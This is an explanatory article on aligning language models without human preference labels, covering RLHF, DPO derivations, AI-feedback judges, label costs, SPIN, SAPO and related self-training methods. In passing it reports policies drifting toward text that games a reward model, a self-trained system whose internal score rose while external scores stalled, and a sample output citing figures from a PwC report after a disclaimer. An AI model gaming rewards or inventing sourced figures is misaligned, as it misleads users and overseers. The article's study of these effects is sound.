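# Aligning language models without human preference labels: self-alignment and self-generated preference methods since 2023

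## Preference training, and what the human labels do in it

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair marked, and train the model to write more like the better answers and less like the worse ones. This stage did much to turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. Originally, paid annotators read both answers and picked the better one. Each pick is a human preference label. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many ways to do without these labels. Some methods base the judgement on written principles or a set of good example answers, while others get it from a stronger model or from the model being trained.

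Suppose a team has an 8-billion-parameter model (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), 10,000 unlabelled prompts and no annotators. It could use any of the newer methods to align the model, that is, to bring its behaviour closer to what people want. The methods differ in what the team has to supply. Because they replace human labels, understanding them requires knowing what those labels do.

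### From text predictor to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues the text it is given but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later training stages, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

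The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers token by token. This teaches the model to answer questions, but the examples don't show which of two acceptable answers is better or what to avoid.

A preference pair can express both. Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and a model after SFT writes two answers:

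- Answer A: "Blot it, don't rub. Rinse from the back with cold water, work in some dish soap, wait ten minutes and wash cold. Keep it out of the dryer until the stain has gone."
- Answer B: "Use a stain remover and then wash the shirt as normal."

An annotator picks A. The prompt and the two answers now form a preference pair, with A marked chosen and B marked rejected. These marks are only relative. As Lambert points out, a chosen answer may be wrong, just less wrong than the other. The marks also don't record whether the annotator liked the steps, the warning about the dryer, or just the length. The model learns what annotators prefer from patterns across thousands of pairs, so if annotators lean towards long answers for whatever reason, it will learn to write long answers.

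Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the first widely used way to train on such picks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that most later work starts from. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked outputs from the resulting models. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model with a changed final layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. In the reinforcement learning step, the SFT model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more probable. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, respectively. The last set needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers.

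Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than to human values at large. The labels therefore determine both which answers are treated as better in training and whose idea of "better" is used. A method without human labels needs another source for both.

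### From a pick to a loss

A reward model produces scores, while annotators produce picks. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers the first. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number representing the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Under this model, annotators sometimes pick the worse answer, and they do so more often when the two rewards are close.

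To fit a reward model, one minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer ("w" for winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The reinforcement learning step then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, with parameters $\theta$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over prompts and the policy's own answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training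 penalizes that distance. The penalty matters because a reward model is only accurate on answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, a policy can drift towards text that scores well but reads badly, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

This works, but it means training several models and generating text throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route. The objective above has an exact solution:

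$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each answer weighted up or down by its reward, and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer, so it is far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, as Bradley–Terry requires, and it cancels. What remains, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

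$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho_w = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad \rho_l = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The average is now over $\mathcal{D}$, the set of preference pairs. The log-ratios $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ measure how far the policy has raised or lowered the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, compared with the reference model. Training requires no separate reward model and no text generation.

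For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio of the chosen answer, A, is +2, so the policy gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. Suppose also that the log-ratio of answer B is −3, so the policy gives it about a twentieth of the reference probability. The margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$, is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The probability is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. The table compares this case with three others.

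| Case ($\beta$ = 0.1) | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, policy equals reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Worked example | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Same policy, label the other way round | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Both answers less likely than before | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The third row shows the effect of reversing the label. If the annotator had picked B, the same policy would have a much higher loss, and training would push it harder and in the opposite direction. DPO weights each pair by one minus the probability in the table, so the pair has a weight of 0.38 with the original label and 0.62 with the reversed one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy can degenerate without this weight. However, the weight also gives a mislabelled pair the most influence when the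 policy already ranks the two responses correctly.

In the last row, the chosen answer has become less likely but the loss has not changed, because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Lambert describes this as common in practice. The probabilities of both answers fall, the rejected one further, and nobody knows exactly where the freed probability goes.

In a DPO dataset, humans decide which answer is the preferred one, $y_w$. The loss doesn't depend on who made that decision, and any other procedure that supplies a preferred and a rejected answer produces data in the same format. The methods since 2023 use such procedures in place of human labels, and the quality of the result depends on how the two answers are chosen.

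### Who writes the answers, and who marks them

On-policy data are answers sampled from the current policy; off-policy data are answers from any other model or from an older version. Lambert notes that with preference data, people use "on-policy" more loosely and include answers from the same family of models. The distinction matters because DPO shifts probability between answers, and the policy learns little from lowering the probability of text it would hardly ever write. Song (2026) notes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that stored answers from stronger models take little computation to use but do not match what the policy produces, while fresh answers match it but take more computation and can be poor enough to destabilise training. Fresh answers also become less representative of the policy as it trains.

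How strictly preference training needs on-policy data is unsettled. Experience with Tülu 3 in 2024 suggested that some of the answers should come from the model being trained. But Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, trained on chosen answers from an outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Lambert also recounts the theory behind this approach, that the contrast within a pair matters more than the source of the answers.

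The labels can come from an LLM judge, a language model that is given the prompt and both answers and asked to score or compare them. Such labels are called AI feedback. Anthropic's Constitutional AI brought them into preference training in 2022 under the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Judges have known biases, and Song lists higher scores for longer answers, for whichever answer comes first, and for text from the judge's own model family. One can correct for some of these, for instance by asking the judge twice with the order of the answers swapped.

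*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, describes the use of AI labels as replacing the human probability of preferring $y_1$ in the Bradley–Terry model with an AI's. Training then fits the AI's probability, even where it differs from the human one.

The quality of preference labels depends on the labeller. People add information from outside the model, but their labels also reflect fatigue, haste and personal taste. A stronger model gives cheap and consistent labels, but it also passes on its abilities and biases, so a gain may come more from the stronger model than from the training method. When the model in training labels its own answers, the preferences are self-generated and add no outside information. If the model has wrongly learned that hot water removes wine stains, it may give that advice and then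 approve it. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also describes datasets that use no judge and instead rank answers by a built-in assumption, such as that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller one's.

High agreement between annotators does not mean their labels are accurate. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students labelled Chinese-language pairs and agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time on 300 of them. LLM annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but this may be because they share the same bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The difference matters for training because noise, unlike bias, tends to average out over thousands of pairs.

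### Why developers wanted to drop the human labels

The most obvious reason to do without human labels is their cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about $1 in 2026, and sometimes more than $10, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. With one pair per prompt, the team with 10,000 prompts would pay from $10,000 to over $100,000 for human labels, and under $100 for AI labels. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives a lower estimate for human labels, $0.50 to $1 per example. It also reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 short maths problems took about an hour on hardware that rented for about $1.75 an hour, so human labels would still be nearly all of the team's costs.

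Human labels are also slow to collect. According to Lambert, a small contract with a data vendor costs around 500,000 dollars and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer discards much of the early data. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. The model changes in the meantime, so the labels describe answers it no longer writes. Jiang and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason why public datasets of human labels are not a full substitute either.

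Human labellers often disagree about which of two answers is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, labellers comparing two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If every comparison were equally hard and labellers judged independently, roughly one label in six would go against the majority view. But the comparisons varied greatly in difficulty. The researchers themselves agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest ones, and about 65% when both summaries were sampled from the same trained policy. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that agreement on long research answers drops when the systems are close in quality. This is a problem for on-policy training, which compares answers from a single policy.

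People do not always agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called an answer only "slightly better", they repeated the choice in 17 of 29 cases. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that weak preferences carry little information. Many projects record how strong each preference is. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, annotators mark an answer "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. Standard DPO ignores preference strength and treats every pair alike.

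Experts also disagree with each other. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons, each rated by two screened experts on a five-point scale, and found that the two disagreed 50.1% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 72%, because a five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between two summaries.

Some tasks are too hard for human annotators to judge reliably. Song notes that raters often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding to give a dependable signal, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) adds that people struggle to evaluate behaviour that exceeds their own ability. Spending more on ordinary annotators does not solve this problem.

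Human labels are still useful. *RLTHF* (2025) started with GPT-4o's labels on a well-known set of human-labelled conversations. Accuracy in predicting the human preference rose from a baseline of 74.7% to 89.6% after people labelled a carefully selected 6% of the data, so those few human judgements evidently contained information that the model's labels lacked. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, but reports that large laboratories still regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

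### The tests behind the results

Studies of these methods often use the same four public tests. Two of the tests use an LLM judge, so they can have the same bias as the training they evaluate.

- AlpacaEval 2.0: an LLM judge compares a model's answers to a set of instructions with those of a fixed GPT-4 baseline, and researchers usually quote the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons the model wins after a statistical correction for answer length.
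- MT-Bench: an LLM judge scores a model's replies in short two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.
- IFEval: a program checks whether answers obey instructions of a checkable kind, such as a request for a poem in which each sentence starts with the letter g.
- Open LLM Leaderboard: a public ranking by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, which averages scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

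## Which human and stronger-model inputs remain

A training method that uses no human preference labels can still depend on people or a stronger model for other inputs. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes external supervision as "relocated rather than removed" across several ways of training models to reason. Supervised fine-tuning needs reference solutions, reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs the correct answers, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions, needs a stronger teacher.

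Anyone planning a project of this kind, or judging someone else's, can start by listing the places where outside judgement enters. There are six:

- the prompts
- the example answers
- the written principles or judging instructions
- the data that teaches a model to judge
- the starting checkpoint, meaning the saved model from which training begins
- the labelled test set that developers use to pick settings and decide when to stop

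### Where the prompts come from

Prompts without answers still contain human input, because someone chose them. Lao (2026), in *Position*, makes this argument about computer vision, where researchers often call training on unlabelled photographs "unsupervised". A photographer framed each shot and a dataset's creator decided to include it, so a centred object reflects two human choices, and the model learns from both. Similarly, if the team's 10,000 prompts all came from a household-advice site, the model would get little practice with medical questions or requests for malware.

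A model can also write the prompts. Wang and colleagues showed how in *Self-Instruct* (2022), starting from 175 tasks that people had written, each with an instruction and one worked example. The procedure is a loop:

1. The researchers show GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative.
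3. GPT-3 writes an example input and answer. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to fit it, because inputs written first tend to lean towards one label.
4. A filter discards any instruction whose wording overlaps too much with one already in the pool, along with those a text model can't carry out, such as requests about images.
5. The remaining instructions join the pool, and the loop starts again.

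The loop might produce a task about candle wax on a tablecloth from a seed task about wine stains. It generated about 52,000 instructions, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3 itself. Of the 200 they checked, 92% described a valid task but only 58% came with a correct answer. This gap is a good reason to keep generated prompts but be more careful with generated answers.

Instruction backtranslation, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from existing text and generates a prompt that the text would answer.

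1. The researchers take 3,200 pairs of human-written instructions and answers and fine-tune LLaMA, Meta's open model, in reverse, so that it predicts the instruction from the answer.
2. This reversed model reads about 500,000 passages of web text and writes a candidate instruction for each.
3. A second model, fine-tuned on the same 3,200 pairs in the usual direction, rates every new pair on a five-point scale.
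4. The researchers train on the best-rated pairs together with the original ones, then use the improved model to rate the candidates again.

A web page about getting wax out of linen would thus be paired with the prompt "How do I remove candle wax from a tablecloth?" People wrote the answers here, but they never saw a prompt.

More recent methods for reasoning need less human input. *On-Policy Self-Training* gives the model only topic descriptors, from which it writes its own problems. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) contrasts two methods that both treat the model's most common answer as correct. R-Zero generates its questions, while TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) trains on the test questions themselves, without labels. People still wrote and vetted those test questions, and voting benefits greatly from well-posed questions with a single answer. Generated questions can be ambiguous,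 so *Learning What to Practice* filters them by difficulty and by how the votes split between the two most common answers.

### Answers, principles and lessons in judging

Some methods, such as the 2024 self-play methods SPIN and SAPO, start from a set of good answers and treat them as the chosen side of each preference pair. Nobody has to compare answers, but a person or another model still has to write the good ones. In SPIN's main experiments, they came from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations generated by ChatGPT. Using such material replaces human judgement with a stronger model's. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) calls it "teacher-derived", meaning that a more capable or better aligned model generated it.

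Written principles are much shorter and can matter just as much. Constitutional AI relies on a short list of them, as does Dromedary, a 2023 model that Sun and colleagues built from LLaMA with sixteen principles and five worked examples. RLCD, also from 2023, requires contrasting descriptions of desired and undesired answers. In the version of RLAIF that Lee and colleagues tested in 2023, the text is an instruction to a judge. Small changes in wording can reverse a label. In the wine stain example, changing the instruction from preferring thorough advice to preferring brevity would switch the judge's choice from the answer with the steps to the shorter one.

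Methods without principles or a judge still contain written rules. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues fine-tune pretrained models on labels that the models generate themselves. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that fit together. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic researchers teach language models to fine-tune themselves*, one of its rules is that two solutions to the same maths problem can't both be correct if their results differ. A person had to decide what counts as a contradiction. Voting methods likewise need a rule for when two answers are the same, which is easy to write for numbers but hard for open-ended answers such as laundry advice.

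Small models may also be poor judges. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) prompted small models to label pairs from three preference datasets. They did badly, which the paper attributes to the models rather than the prompt wording. However, their internal activations did contain information about which response was preferred. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, could recover that information after training on 500 labelled pairs. With the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the probe beat an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels in two of three settings. The team's model is more than ten times as large, so it may judge better when prompted, but the team would have to check. The probe method also still needs the 500 labels.

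Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which the model grades its own answers, began with about 1,600 sample judgements that agreed with human rankings. SPPO, another self-play method, relied on human labels indirectly. Its main experiments ranked the answers with PairRM, a small separate model already trained on human preference data, although Song describes SPPO as a game "without external oracles".

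### The checkpoint and the test set

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in a base version and an Instruct version, and trained the Instruct version on human preference labels. A team that starts from Instruct still relies on Meta's labels, even if it collects none itself. *First SFT, Second RL, Third UPT* introduced MM-UPT, a method for models that handle images as well as text. As the title indicates, unsupervised post-training (UPT) follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), and the paper's claim that the method works "without any external supervision" applies to this third stage.

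*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) trained models from scratch on SFT datasets alone, and they achieved "non-negligible results" on very hard benchmarks. Those datasets evidently contain much of what the benchmarks measure, and a released Instruct model has usually trained on similar data. The Decoder reports that ICM did no better than chance at learning a personal preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model corresponded to that preference. Similarly, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* finds that all methods that take their reward from the model itself sharpen the distribution the model started with.

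Researchers may credit their method with an ability that came from the pretrained model it uses. Lao examined 287 papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, that had "unsupervised" in their titles between 2020 and 2025. The papers relied increasingly on pretrained models from elsewhere, most of them from a few model families. Lao asks researchers to state which parts of a pipeline are label-free and which depend on human supervision. With language models, one useful check is to also run the method starting from the model's base version.

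Of these inputs, papers are least likely to count the labelled test set, since no training step uses it. But developers may need labels to decide when to stop self-training. *Learning What to Practice* mentions SRT, a voting method whose gains gave way to collapse in longer runs, so its result depends on when someone stops it. If a developer chooses the stopping point by checking 500 labelled examples, the method has used 500 labels. The judgement can also come from a stronger model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts, and the researchers used the comparisons to decide when to stop.

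A model's own development score is a poor substitute for an external score. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports on an automated system that post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds without human intervention. In the weakest area of reasoning, new candidates raised the internal score to record highs while the external score did not move. The system could detect this only because it had access to the external score, and it then changed its search to favour candidates that improved that score.

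### Twelve methods, input by input

The table lists the outside inputs used in each method's main published experiments. "None" means no separate input of that kind. The last column shows what the researchers measured against, which is not always what they tuned on.

| Method | Prompts | Example answers | Principles, instructions or rules | Data that teaches judging | Starting checkpoint | Outside test |
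|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Generated from 175 human-written tasks | One per seed task | None for judging | None | GPT-3, base | Labelled tasks, human ratings |
| Instruction backtranslation | Generated from web text | 3,200 human-written, plus web text | Five-point scale | None | LLaMA, base | Human and GPT-4 comparisons |
| Constitutional AI | Human-written and generated | A few worked critiques | Written principles | Human labels for helpfulness | Base; an RLHF model writes the drafts | Human comparisons |
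| Dromedary | Generated from 195 seed prompts | Five worked examples | Sixteen principles | None | LLaMA 65B, base | Benchmarks, GPT-4 comparisons |
| RLAIF (Lee and colleagues) | Human-written | Human-written summaries | Judging instructions | None; an off-the-shelf model judges | SFT model | Human comparisons |
| RLCD | Mostly human-written | None | Opposed descriptions | None | LLaMA 7B, no preference training | Human and GPT-4 comparisons |
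| SPIN | ChatGPT-written | ChatGPT-written | None | None | SFT model | Open LLM Leaderboard, MT-Bench |
| SPPO | Existing public collection | None | None | Human preference data, inside PairRM | Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Generated from human-written examples | 3,200 human-written | Five-point scale | About 1,600 judgements matched to human rankings | Llama 2 70B, base | Claude 2, GPT-4 and human comparisons |
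| ICM | Existing unlabelled questions | None | Consistency rules | None | Pretrained model | Labelled benchmarks |
| TTRL | Benchmark test questions | None | Rule for matching answers | None | Base and Instruct models | Answer keys |
| R-Zero | Generated | None | Question-writing instructions, rule for matching answers | None | Base model | Answer keys |

The middle columns have many gaps, but every method has a starting checkpoint and an outside test. R-Zero comes closest to needing nothing else, and it works on problems whose answers a program can compare. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* takes a similar approach, using only the model's own generations and a majority vote. Its title fairly describes the training signal, but the method still needs an existing model to do the voting.

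### How surveys divide the field

Surveys sort these methods in different ways, and the same method can look more or less independent depending on the scheme.

*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) classifies alignment methods by the source of the alignment signal. The signal can come from assumptions that let a model improve on its own outputs (which the survey calls inductive bias), from imitating another model, from another model's feedback, or from an environment such as a software tool or public opinion. The survey puts SPIN under inductive bias, which it defines as needing no training signal beyond the model itself. That definition fits SPIN poorly, because SPIN needs a full set of example answers. Constitutional AI appears twice, because the model criticises itself and because people supply the principles. Both placements are reasonable, which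 suggests that a team can't learn what it has to provide from a single label per method.

Song's 2026 survey groups methods by stage of the data pipeline: generating the answers, evaluating them, and turning the evaluations into scores, pairs or ranked groups for training. This works well for someone building a system because each stage is a separate decision. SPIN belongs to the first stage and Self-Rewarding Language Models to the second. The grouping provides little information about the starting checkpoint, which exists before the pipeline begins. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) mainly distinguish off-policy from on-policy learning. That distinction separates SPIN's chosen answers from its rejected ones but doesn't show who judged either.

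The scheme in Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, published in August, asks what people must keep supplying while the model learns. It is a ladder with five levels:

- L0: people judge individual answers.
- L1: human judgement goes into a reusable evaluator, such as a reward model.
- L2: rewards no longer depend on human evaluation, as when a model's answers vote.
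- L3: the model's tasks and environments also no longer depend on continued human design.
- L4: the policy, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together. Yang and colleagues call this level idealised.

On this ladder, TTRL would sit at L2 and R-Zero close to L3. The ladder is the best of these schemes for estimating ongoing inputs, but it leaves out anything people supply once. Starting from a preference-trained checkpoint doesn't lower a method's level, however many labels went into that checkpoint. Yang and colleagues state that the ladder does not measure a system's built-in human knowledge, reliability or alignment. Cao and colleagues write that automated alignment does not mean the complete absence of human involvement.

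### What the team can use

The team with the 8-billion-parameter model has one of the six inputs in full, its 10,000 prompts. It also has a checkpoint and should record whether that is a base or an Instruct version. An Instruct version will probably follow judging instructions better, but any improvement would then build on human labels that someone else collected.

A team without example answers can't use SPIN or SAPO unless it writes some or gets them from a stronger model. It can use methods based on written principles or opposed prompts, which require it to write only about a page of text. It could also let the model grade its own answers, provided it first tests the model as a judge. Agreement methods suit only prompts whose answers the team can match automatically, so they may work for arithmetic problems but not for a question about removing a wine stain. Joint preference optimisation,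 which compares answers to different prompts, would also need a judge.

A team with no annotators and no test set has to make a test set itself. Its own members could judge 200 pairs in ten hours, at three minutes each. With that many comparisons, a measured win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect a serious decline but not to choose between two similar methods.

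## Using good example answers and generating the worse ones

A team that has good example answers can use them as the chosen side of each preference pair and have the model write the rejected side. In the wine stain example, the detailed answer might come from a laundry guide and the vague one from the model. Labeling pairs this way assumes that the example answers are better than what the model currently writes.

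The alternative, more SFT on the same examples, soon stops helping. When Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, gave an already fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model one more pass over its examples, its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 58.14 to 57.23. Unlike SFT, training on preference pairs also lowers the probability of the model's current answers.

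### SPIN: training against the previous version

The method that Chen and colleagues proposed, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), is a loop:

1. The current model, which has already gone through SFT, writes one answer to each prompt in the example set.
2. Each example becomes a chosen answer, and the model's own answer becomes the rejected one.
3. Training on these pairs produces a new model, with the current model as the reference.
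4. The new model takes the place of the current one, and the loop starts again.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is the example, $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$, and $y'$ is the answer it wrote. This is the DPO loss with a reference model that changes every round.

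Learning stops once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the examples. Each pair is then equally likely to appear with its two answers swapped. If the model shifts so that one ordering has a margin of 0.5, the swapped ordering has a margin of −0.5. The losses at those margins are 0.47 and 0.97, and their average of 0.72 is higher than the 0.69 from leaving the model unchanged. Any other shift also raises the average loss, because the loss increases more when the margin drops below zero than it decreases when the margin rises above zero by the same amount. If the two distributions differ, some change to the model lowers the loss for a suitable $\beta$. Chen and colleagues prove both this and the stopping result, assuming the model can reproduce the examples' distribution.

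The value of $\beta$ matters more than this suggests. Training a round to its exact optimum gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of the examples. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The examples use the first one 60% of the time, and the model uses each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, one round takes the model to exactly 60%. With $\beta = 5$ it gets to 52%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it shoots past the target to 98%. Repeated exact rounds would settle at 60% only if $\beta$ were above 0.5. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in every round but the last, where they used 5. Their low learning rate and short rounds presumably kept training well short of the exact optimum, so the proof doesn't guarantee that their runs would end at the examples' distribution.

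The main experiment used 50,000 prompts from UltraChat. The paper calls the example answers human, although ChatGPT wrote them. In the table, GSM8K consists of school maths problems, TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions, and MMLU of exam questions in many subjects.

| Model | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
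| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | not given |
| DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | not given |

From the second round on, SPIN scored higher on average than a model trained from the same checkpoint on GPT-4's labels. Most of the gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, while its MMLU score fell by about a point. Extra training passes within the first round did not match the results of a second round with fresh answers. The whole run took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, mostly for training rather than generation.

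The gains shrink from round to round (2.66, 1.32, 0.85, 0.19). This could be because the model is approaching the examples, but Chen and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ fiftyfold for the last one, and either change alone would shrink the gains.

Labels still helped after SPIN had levelled off. Chen and colleagues trained the final model further with DPO on GPT-4's pairs and report an average score of 64.05. The six scores behind that figure average 64.74, so the improvement was about 1.6 points instead of the 0.9 they report.

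A model can learn to repeat a disclaimer from its examples without learning to be cautious, as happened in one sample output. The question was how the economy of Horsham, an English town, compares with its neighbours. The example answer says it has no current data and suggests official sources. After three rounds, the model opened with a similar disclaimer but then gave growth forecasts of 2.3% and 2.8%, which it credited to a 2019 report by the accountancy firm PwC.

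### SAPO: rewriting part of an example

SPIN has to write a full set of answers before each round, and those answers go out of date as the model trains. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization*, generate and train in small alternating steps instead. Their method, SAPO, also keeps most of the example and replaces only a piece of it:

1. Pick a random point in the example answer and cut the text into A (everything before that point), B (up to 256 tokens after it) and C (whatever is left).
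2. Give the prompt and A to a second copy of the model, which writes a replacement for B, called B′.
3. Join A, B′ and C to make the rejected answer. The original example is the chosen one.
4. Store the pair in a buffer that holds 2,000 pairs and drops the oldest first.
5. Draw a random batch from the buffer, favouring the pairs that training has used least, and update the model with DPO or ORPO.
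6. After every two updates, move the second copy's parameters halfway towards the model's.

The second copy is an exponential moving average of the model, which smooths out short-term swings in the parameters. It moves halfway toward the current model each time it updates, so it is only a few updates behind. The buffer causes more of the delay because it can hold pairs from the past quarter of a pass through the data. Early pairs tend to be easy because B′ is clumsy, and harder pairs replace them as the model improves.

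Step 2 follows the paper's description. The paper's pseudocode also gives B to the second copy, which would show that copy the text it is supposed to replace.

The wine stain answer could split like this:

- A: "Blot it, don't rub."
- B: "Rinse from the back with cold water, work in some dish soap,"
- C: "wait ten minutes and wash cold. Keep it out of the dryer until the stain has gone."

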